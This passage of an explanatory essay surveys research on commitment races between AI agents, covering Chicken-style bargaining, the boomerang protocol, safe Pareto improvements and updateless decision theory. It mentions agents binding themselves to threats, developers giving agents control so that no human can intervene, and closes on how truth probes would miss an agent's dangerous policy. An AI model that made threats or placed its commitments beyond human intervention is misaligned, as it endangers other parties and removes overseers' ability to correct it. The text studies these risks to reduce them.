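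Milder confidence can be enough. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting between Ann and Bob. Ann's favourite slot gives her a payoff of 3 and Bob 1, and Bob's favourite does the reverse. A third slot gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get nothing.

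Suppose Ann and Bob each send a software assistant to agree on a meeting time, and each assistant can read the other's code. Ann thinks Bob will probably send one that requests his favourite slot but accepts hers if her assistant always insists on it. Her best choice is then an assistant that always insists. Bob believes the same about Ann and makes the same choice, so they never meet. Reading the code doesn't help, because neither assistant is programmed to back down.

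### Whether capable agents would be so crude

Kokotajlo argues that even advanced AI systems may commit before they are as wise as they will later become, because they have to weigh the benefits of thinking longer against those of committing sooner. This is his reply to the objection that such systems would see the danger and choose better commitments. Another objection is that a system persuaded to commit before others do would also fall for many other bad arguments for acting urgently, and so would be harmless. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

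Threats and ruinous fights are also fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo thinks this may be partly because people are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't commit to it. An AI system might bind itself by changing its code, and others might find its commitment easier to believe. It may also be harder to retaliate against. And if it doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents later, it has less reason to build a reputation for resisting threats.

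*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report that cites his argument, notes that an AI agent's commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. People who want their agents to win concessions may therefore give those agents more control.

Others doubt that a sensible agent would give in so readily. Clifton mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for bargainers who disagree about what is fair. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 10 dollars, and Ann thinks 5 each is fair. Bob demands 6, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Under the proposal, she accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths. Bob then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so he would have done better to ask for half, but they still usually reach a deal.

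In Chicken, Ann could respond to a committed driver by swerving slightly less than half the time. Committing would then earn Bob slightly less than 2 on average, so he would do better to wait. Ann would no longer be a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, because she would sometimes crash when swerving would earn her 1.

Her policy can discourage Bob only if he learns of it before he commits. It raises her payoff from 1 to 2 if he checks first, but lowers it from 1 to about one half if he has already committed. So the policy is worth having if more than a third of the drivers who would exploit a coward check before committing. But a driver racing to commit has a reason not to check, because he might learn that he should back down.

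Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. His argument shows how one kind of agent could get drawn into a race, but it doesn't establish how common such agents will be.

### Commitments that can be withdrawn

One proposed remedy, the *boomerang protocol*, gives agents time to reconsider their commitments. It needs a shared registry, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each agent publishes a commitment. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, such as one minute. Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, which it reveals afterwards. Only the agent whose period ends later may make its decision depend on the other's.

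Suppose Ann commits to going straight, and Bob, who hasn't noticed, commits a second later. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit a decision to withdraw if Ann doesn't. She keeps her commitment, he withdraws his, and she gets 4 while he gets 1. If drivers always behave this way and each is equally likely to be first, both should commit every time. Nobody crashes, and each expects 2.5, compared with the 2 they could expect without commitments.

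The decisions are secret because agents would otherwise race to be the first to reveal a final decision. To discourage leaks, one rule lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment. Another rule lets Bob make a late offer that Ann can take into account. If the payoffs are in money, he could offer to swerve and pay her 1.5 if she withdraws. Both would then swerve, leaving her with 4.5 and him with 1.5.

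But Bob can decide to keep his commitment whatever Ann does, even though he made it second. If she thinks there is more than a three-quarters chance that he will keep it, she should withdraw hers. A reputation for ruthlessness would help him, and so would a sincere belief that drivers like Ann always back down, if she knew he held it. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a similar concern about AIs that promise to drop a demand if it clashes with someone else's. Others could exploit the promise by demanding more, so an AI may prefer an unconditional commitment.

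Agents could also evade the rules by announcing a decision publicly and paying a reliable intermediary to seal and submit it. More simply, they could commit outside the registry, so the protocol works only if commitments there are harder to make or less credible. An agent whose training has left it certain that others will yield has already made such a commitment, and a minute's delay gives it no reason to reconsider.

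### Making the conflict less harmful

Another remedy accepts that demands may be incompatible and tries to make the resulting conflict less destructive. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Whether a change is a Pareto improvement often depends on how people would have played without it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing between letting two people play Chicken and giving each a fixed sum. With the payoffs used here, a fixed 2.5 each is better than randomising, but worse for a driver who would otherwise have got 4. A *safe Pareto improvement* leaves nobody worse off, however they would have played without it.

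*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or yield it. Normally both would send armies, because a country without one risks invasion. Instead, each country tells its representative to leave the army at home, provided the other country gives the same instruction. If both representatives demand the desert, they must also treat that outcome as equal to war.

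| What the representatives do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs they act on without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they will make the same choices. In the symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert one time in four, and each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The change never leaves either country worse off, so the countries don't need to know how often their representatives will demand the desert.

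This could help two overconfident agents, who may reject any ordinary deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that two drivers in Chicken may each expect to go straight while the other swerves. With the payoffs used here, both expect 4, so neither would settle for 3. The drivers might also claim to expect 4 when they don't.

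Chicken is a hard case because the drivers have no harmless way to clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that letting players pay each other creates safe improvements in some versions of the game, but their conditions rule out such improvements for the payoffs used here. If the payoffs were in money, a scheme involving an outsider would still work. The drivers would play a round of Chicken on paper, then both swerve in reality, earning 6 in total. Each would keep only what the round on paper would have paid, and the rest would go to the outsider, who would have bought the right to it in advance.

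An imaginary crash pays the outsider 6, and an imaginary round in which one driver swerves pays 1. If the outsider expects each driver to go straight half the time, this right is worth 6/4 + 1/2, or 2. If the drivers sell it for that price and split the money, each driver's expected payoff rises from 2 to 3, and nobody really crashes. The drivers have to agree to the scheme before they start racing to commit, because they mustn't make other commitments before the sale. They also need a way to enforce it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards, such as a promise not to take certain actions.

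DiGiovanni and colleagues use programs that keep their original demands but add a fallback for when those demands clash. The two scheduling assistants could fall back on the third slot, which gives each person 1. The fallback doesn't reward Bob for being stubborn, because he would also get 1 by accepting Ann's favourite slot. Under certain assumptions, each agent is willing to use a fallback that guarantees everyone at least their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one that allows no Pareto improvement. In Chicken, this guarantee is also 1.

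The main assumptions in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, are that agents commit independently, that everyone can verify the commitments, and that no agent expects others to bargain harder because it has a fallback.

The assumption about harder bargaining matters because a fallback makes commitment less risky. Suppose two committed drivers get 1 each instead of crashing. If they still commit two times in three, each averages about 1.78 instead of 1.33. But committing is now at least as good as waiting, whatever the other driver does, so both may always commit, and each would then get only 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore looks for arrangements in which an agent's demands don't depend on whether the other side accepts the fallback. Two drivers who are each certain the other will yield would benefit from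 the fallback anyway, since without it they would always crash.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that early decisions could rule out these arrangements. For example, if a developer forbids an AI from changing its values without human approval, the AI might be unable to adopt a useful safeguard when no human is available.

Finally, agents may disagree about which fallback to use. Two countries could replace a war with a lottery for the disputed land, but Macé and colleagues note that one might want the odds to match its chance of winning a war while the other wants even odds. If Ann puts her chance of winning at 70% and Bob puts his at 60%, they will also disagree about what the matching odds are. They might instead accept the result of a simulated war, which the Center on Long-Term Risk gives as an example of a safe Pareto improvement. If both trust the simulation, their optimism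 needn't prevent an agreement, because each expects to do well in it.

Harmless fights would also remove a penalty that limits overconfidence. In the earlier land dispute, overconfidence stopped spreading at three quarters of the population because two overconfident people fought and got only 0.4 each. If they simulated the fight instead and made the same demands as before, they would average 0.5 each. Overconfident people would then do better than others against every opponent, so overconfidence would spread to everyone. Every dispute would go to the simulator, and people would average 0.5 instead of 0.444.

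## Does ignoring what one has learned prevent the race or cause it?

Drivers in a commitment race avoid learning about each other because a driver who finds out that the other has committed will swerve. But the news hurts her only because she changes her policy in response. She could learn all about the other driver and still follow the policy that looked best before she learned any of it. Decision theorists call this *updatelessness*. Some AI researchers expect it to make commitment races pointless, while others think it would just make them start earlier.

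### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives the standard illustration. Omega, a trustworthy being that can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks Ann for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid after tails. Ann learns of this only after the coin has landed tails.

Paying now gets her nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 4,950 dollars (half of 10,000 minus half of 100), and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. When an ordinary agent sees tails, it lowers its probability of heads from a half to zero and refuses to pay, though before the toss it would have signed a contract forcing it to pay. An updateless agent pays without a contract. It knows that the coin landed tails, but it still chooses the policy with the highest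 expected value under its *prior*, the probabilities it started with. An ordinary agent picks the action *a* with the highest E(*u*(*a*) | *e*), where *e* is the evidence. An updateless agent picks the policy *π*, a plan for every piece of evidence it might see, with the highest E[*u*(*π*)].

Choosing the best action after learning something usually leads to the same decision as following the policy that was best beforehand. For the collector who consulted an expert about a painting, both methods meant buying after a good verdict and passing after a bad one. The methods differ only when Ann's payoff in one situation depends on what she would do in another, as it can when somebody predicts or inspects her.

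Bob was in that position when he saw the coin that decided which of his two gambles was right, and he lost Ann's trust. An updateless Bob compares his policies as they looked before the toss, when the plain choice was worth more because Ann would trust him. So he makes the plain choice even after seeing the coin, and gets 2 instead of 1.5, provided Ann can tell that he is updateless.

### An updateless driver

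In Chicken, suppose Bob can predict Ann's policy and decides first whether to commit to going straight. If she would swerve on learning that he has committed, he commits and she gets 1. If she would go straight whatever he did, he swerves and she gets 4. So going straight regardless looks like her best policy beforehand. But if Bob commits anyway, an updateless Ann will still go straight and crash, even though she knows he has committed, just as she would pay Omega even though she knew the coin had landed tails.

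Ann would adopt this policy only if her prior made such a crash unlikely enough. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider a "crazy" Bob, who goes straight whatever Ann's policy is, possibly just because he predicted her wrongly. If her prior gives this kind of Bob probability *k*, going straight regardless is worth 4(1 − *k*) to her and giving way is worth 1, so she should go straight regardless only if *k* is below three quarters. In their own example, a crash is far worse, equivalent to −26 here, so the limit is one in ten.

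Ignorance, a distorted belief or a contract could have kept Ann on the same course, but what she knows differs in each case, and so does the way it can harm her in other situations.

| What keeps Ann going straight | What she believes once Bob has committed | Where else it can hurt her |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | She has no idea what he has done | Wherever she needs the facts or messages she missed |
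| A distorted belief | He will swerve | In every decision that uses the belief |
| A contract or a missing steering wheel | He will go straight | Only where the device binds her |
| An updateless policy | He will go straight | Wherever others respond to her policy and her prior is wrong |

An updateless driver gets the same bargaining effect as a driver who has painted over her windscreen, but she can still see the road. Unlike Schelling's buyer on the ship, she can receive useful offers. She would refuse a bet that Bob is about to swerve, while a deluded driver would accept it. And unlike a delegate under contract, she has no partner to renegotiate with.

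But her policy is harder to show Bob than a missing steering wheel, because he has to read an agent's decision rule to recognise that it is updateless. Reading only its beliefs would mislead him, as it did when he met an accurate agent with a hidden rule never to swerve.

The private choices proposed earlier for telling bluffs from false beliefs might not identify an updateless agent either. If an opponent will never hear about a choice and can't respond to it, standing firm brings no concessions. The agent would therefore turn down the overpriced ticket and accept the final offer, as a bluffer would. It would differ from the bluffer only when an opponent could respond to its policy.

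### Why such an agent could afford to look

In 2024 the AI researcher Martín Soto argued that updatelessness would not solve the problem of commitment races, and the replies to him included some of the best arguments that it would. Yudkowsky objected to the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information. Such an agent reacts to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so it can always act as it would have without the news. It has a reason to stay ignorant only if someone would accept a loss to punish it just for knowing something. On this view, Bob gains nothing by committing first if Ann's policy is to give him less when he does.

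Another reply treated the choice of a decision procedure as a move in the game. If Ann's agent always yields to committed rivals, Bob should send an agent that commits and make its commitment as obvious as he can. Ann should therefore choose a procedure under which Bob does best by sending a cooperative agent. Her agent first tries to agree with his on an outcome that is good for both. If that fails, it keeps Bob's expected payoff slightly below what cooperation would have brought him and, within that limit, does the best it can for Ann.

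In Chicken, this could mean that Ann swerves if Bob swerves, and goes straight slightly more than a quarter of the time if he doesn't. Bob then gets 3 by swerving and, on average, slightly less than 3 by going straight. This deterrent requires a lower chance of crashing than the one described earlier, in which Ann crashed into committed drivers more than half the time, because Bob now has more to lose by committing. But after seeing Bob swerve, Ann must swerve too and get 3, whereas an ordinary agent would go straight and get 4.

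The next table gives Ann's payoff against three kinds of driver. An opportunist predicts her policy and makes the best reply to it, a cooperator follows the policy just described, and a crazy driver never swerves.

| Ann's policy | Against an opportunist | Against a cooperator | Against a crazy driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to commitments | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Always go straight | 4 | Slightly less than 3 | 0 |
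| Cooperate, but deter | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

Always going straight does better than the cooperative policy only against opportunists, who yield to a driver who does this. Going straight every time is worthwhile for Ann only if she expects to meet at least three opportunists for every four crazy drivers. If most agents adopted the cooperative policy, they would find few opportunists to exploit and have little reason to race.

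### The race moves back to the prior

Soto accepts that an updateless agent needn't fear information, but objects that the agent must decide in advance, using only its prior, which information will affect its actions.

Suppose Ann and Bob each send an updateless agent, and each agent starts out 80% sure that the other is an opportunist and 20% sure that it is crazy. Each expects 3.2 from always going straight, 2.55 from the cooperative policy and 1 from giving way, so both choose to go straight. Before they meet, each may learn for certain what the other has chosen, but they still crash despite their accurate beliefs, because both have adopted policies that ignore this information. An ordinary agent that saw the other's commitment in time would have swerved.

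Agents with good intentions can also lock in incompatible policies. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, Ann's agent sometimes turns down a demand for 6 dollars out of 10 to discourage greed. If Bob's agent sincerely thinks that 6 is fair, the deal falls through more than one time in six, even though neither agent meant to exploit the other. Soto adds that Bob's agent might have a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from its own, in which case Ann's agent would provoke a fight by trying to deter greed.

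Soto describes a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. Ann can avoid crashes by acting on what she learns about Bob, but then Bob can gain by controlling what she learns. Ignoring what she learns prevents him from manipulating her, but leaves her relying on her early guesses. Soto argues that she can't escape the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would itself depend on everything she had learned, so Bob could exploit it too. If it didn't depend on any of that, she would be back to a policy she chose in advance.

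The trade-off would disappear if Ann knew exactly when each piece of information would matter. Soto illustrates this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit's only other use were to answer a question on a television quiz, an agent could plan to calculate it during the quiz and then forget it. Real agents, however, rarely know in advance how a fact will be useful.

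The version with pi also shows that an agent can acquire dangerous information just by thinking, as Kokotajlo's consequentialists do when they work out that a rival will commit. One reply to Soto suggested that agents should act on whatever they calculate and be updateless only about what they observe. Thinking clearly would then never look harmful, though such an agent would refuse to pay in the version with pi. Soto doubted that the two kinds of information can be cleanly separated, but he was more worried that other agents wouldn't limit their updatelessness in this way. Bob's agent could commit without thinking about Ann's, and Ann's agent would work this out and yield.

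Updateless agents can still race, even though a program's output is determined before it runs, because neither agent knows its own output or the other's until it has done the calculation. Until then each acts on guesses, and one of them can stop thinking sooner and settle its policy, though it will understand less. They race over how early each fixes the prior from which it will judge everything else.

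### Whether capable agents would agree

Yudkowsky expects highly capable agents to solve this, since both would see that a crash is wasteful. Soto answers that greater ability helps reliably only with tasks that don't get harder as the agent improves. A better Go program is more likely to beat a given human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Smarter bargainers may find safer ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to take a little more than their share. He accepts that the first effect might outweigh the second, but he hasn't seen a convincing argument that it must.

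Wei Dai, who devised *updateless decision theory* (UDT), the best-known updateless theory, is also less confident than Yudkowsky. He has worked on commitment races on and off since 2009, but could not turn Yudkowsky's answer for one bargaining game into a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) offers a more optimistic argument about artificial superintelligence, or ASI. An agent needs to commit only before it examines its rival's commitment, so it has plenty of time to think. Since both will commit without looking, each should choose a demand that is likely to fit with the other's, and should limit the damage if it doesn't. Suppose each demands *d* per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share left for it, and then a further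 half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand. If *x* is what each ends up with,

*x* = (100 − *d*) − (*d* − *x*)/2, so *x* = 200 − 3*d*

If both demand 51%, each keeps 47%, which is a small loss, but if both demand 60%, each keeps only 20%. The scheme therefore needs agents whose ideas of a fair share are already close.

Its author soon found what may be a fatal flaw. Ann could add an exception to her policy, to yield to anyone who made an unconditional demand before they could have known about the exception. Yielding to such agents is better than fighting them, and it doesn't seem to encourage others, because only those who didn't know about the exception qualify. But if everybody adds it, an agent that commits blindly wins after all, so ignorance would be an advantage again and the race could return.

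### Between the extremes

Several proposals let an agent revise its prior without responding to everything it learns. Macé and colleagues worry that a race could push an AI system to adopt a policy before it has thought of some relevant possibilities. Suppose it has never occurred to Ann that a driver might be crazy. Her policy is to go straight, and then she sees that Bob has committed to going straight. A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps its policy and crashes. An *open-minded* one asks what its prior should have been if it had thought of crazy drivers at the start, and switches to the policy that is best under that prior. In the version where a crash is worth −26, an open-minded Ann swerves if she concludes she should have given crazy drivers a probability above one in ten.

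After seeing Bob's commitment, open-minded Ann asks only how likely such drivers should have seemed beforehand. If that probability is one in twenty, she still goes straight, whereas an agent that updated in the ordinary way would swerve as soon as it saw the commitment.

An opportunist can exploit her willingness to revise her prior. He deliberately commits to not swerving, which makes her consider that he might be crazy, so she swerves and gets 1 instead of 4. She could refuse to revise her prior whenever doing so would make her exploitable, but then she would crash into drivers who really are crazy. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no policy can both prevent this kind of exploitation and be optimal under the revised prior. They prefer to accept some exploitation.

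Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a failure that can happen even when an agent has foreseen every possibility. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another 100 dollars because of the same coin toss. The calculation is the same each time, so an updateless agent pays forever. After 100 weeks it has given up 10,000 dollars for the sake of a world that it knows isn't real. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a short reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes UDT as a theory that "in some senses, does not learn". Demski considers requiring an agent to update on every fact eventually, so that it would pay Omega for a while and then stop. In repeated games of Chicken, such an agent would eventually adapt to a rival that never swerved, though a patient rival might exploit that.

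In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski treats an agent's hypotheses as if they were bargaining with one another. Ordinary updating is the fallback if they can't agree, and the agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback. His example is an AI that thinks people are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows. Making puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and making rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. People also care just as much about what the AI would have done if their values had been different. Always making rainbows then has an expected value of 100, compared with 95 for finding out what people want and making it. A plain updateless AI would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people wanted puppies. The bargaining rule prevents this because it guarantees the puppy hypothesis at least as much as ordinary updating would give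 it.

The same rule seems too cautious for Chicken. Suppose Ann's two hypotheses are that Bob is an opportunist and that he is crazy. Ordinary updating gets her a payoff of 1 in either case. Any policy that deters opportunists gets her less than 1 if Bob is crazy, with nothing to offset the loss under that hypothesis. The rule therefore rejects such policies, so Ann gives way and opportunists exploit her. Demski had noticed the same difficulty with counterfactual mugging in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, and suggested that bargains between hypotheses might cover many situations at once. He also concedes that two hypotheses with exactly opposite goals would block any gains.

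Kokotajlo has suggested that agents could control the order in which they learn, studying bargaining in general first and thinking about particular rivals only after adopting a strategy with good properties. This would help if rivals were equally patient, but it would not protect an agent from a rival that has already committed.

Defenders of pure updatelessness argue that compromises are unstable, because an agent that expects to update later has a reason to rewrite itself now so that it won't. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no proof that updateless agents would keep their own rule either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results on when they would keep it.

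### A bad prior and a false belief

In a single game of Chicken, a badly chosen prior can have the same effect as a distorted belief. Ann goes straight if she is updateless and started out too sure that Bob would yield, or if she is deluded and still thinks he will. If rivals can read the whole decision rule, selection can therefore favour overoptimistic priors for the same reason it favours delusion when rivals can read beliefs. Selection stops favouring these priors once optimists mostly crash into each other.

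Soto gives one reason why agents that rely so heavily on their priors might not last. A gambler who stakes everything on each favourable bet has the highest expected wealth but usually goes broke, while one who stakes only part of his money survives. Similarly, agents that update on what they learn might outlast updateless ones, unless other agents exploit the updating ones so badly that they run out of resources first. Soto leaves open which effect would be stronger, in training or in later competition.

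The two errors have different effects outside the game. An updateless firm owner who starts out overestimating demand will still correct her output in a town where she has no competitor, because adjusting to sales is the best policy there on almost any reasonable prior. A distorted belief about demand would hurt her in that town too, whereas a bad prior hurts her mainly when she thinks someone is responding to her policy.

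In those situations, however, an updateless agent can be harder to correct than a deluded one. Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance to being born in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update like an ordinary agent. An updateless agent with this prior that finds itself on Earth knows there are no lizards, but it still turns down Omega's offer every time, because accepting would have lost it the lizards' reward if it had been born in Lizard World. More evidence can't correct the agent, since it already believes the truth. A deluded driver might change her mind when she sees Bob's car coming, but an updateless driver has already seen the car and is following her policy anyway.

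A lie detector or a truth probe would find nothing wrong with such an agent. Arguing with it about the facts wouldn't change its behaviour, though this did expose some of the shallower false beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. To predict that it would crash, an inspector would need to know what prior it was acting on and which information its policy ignored.
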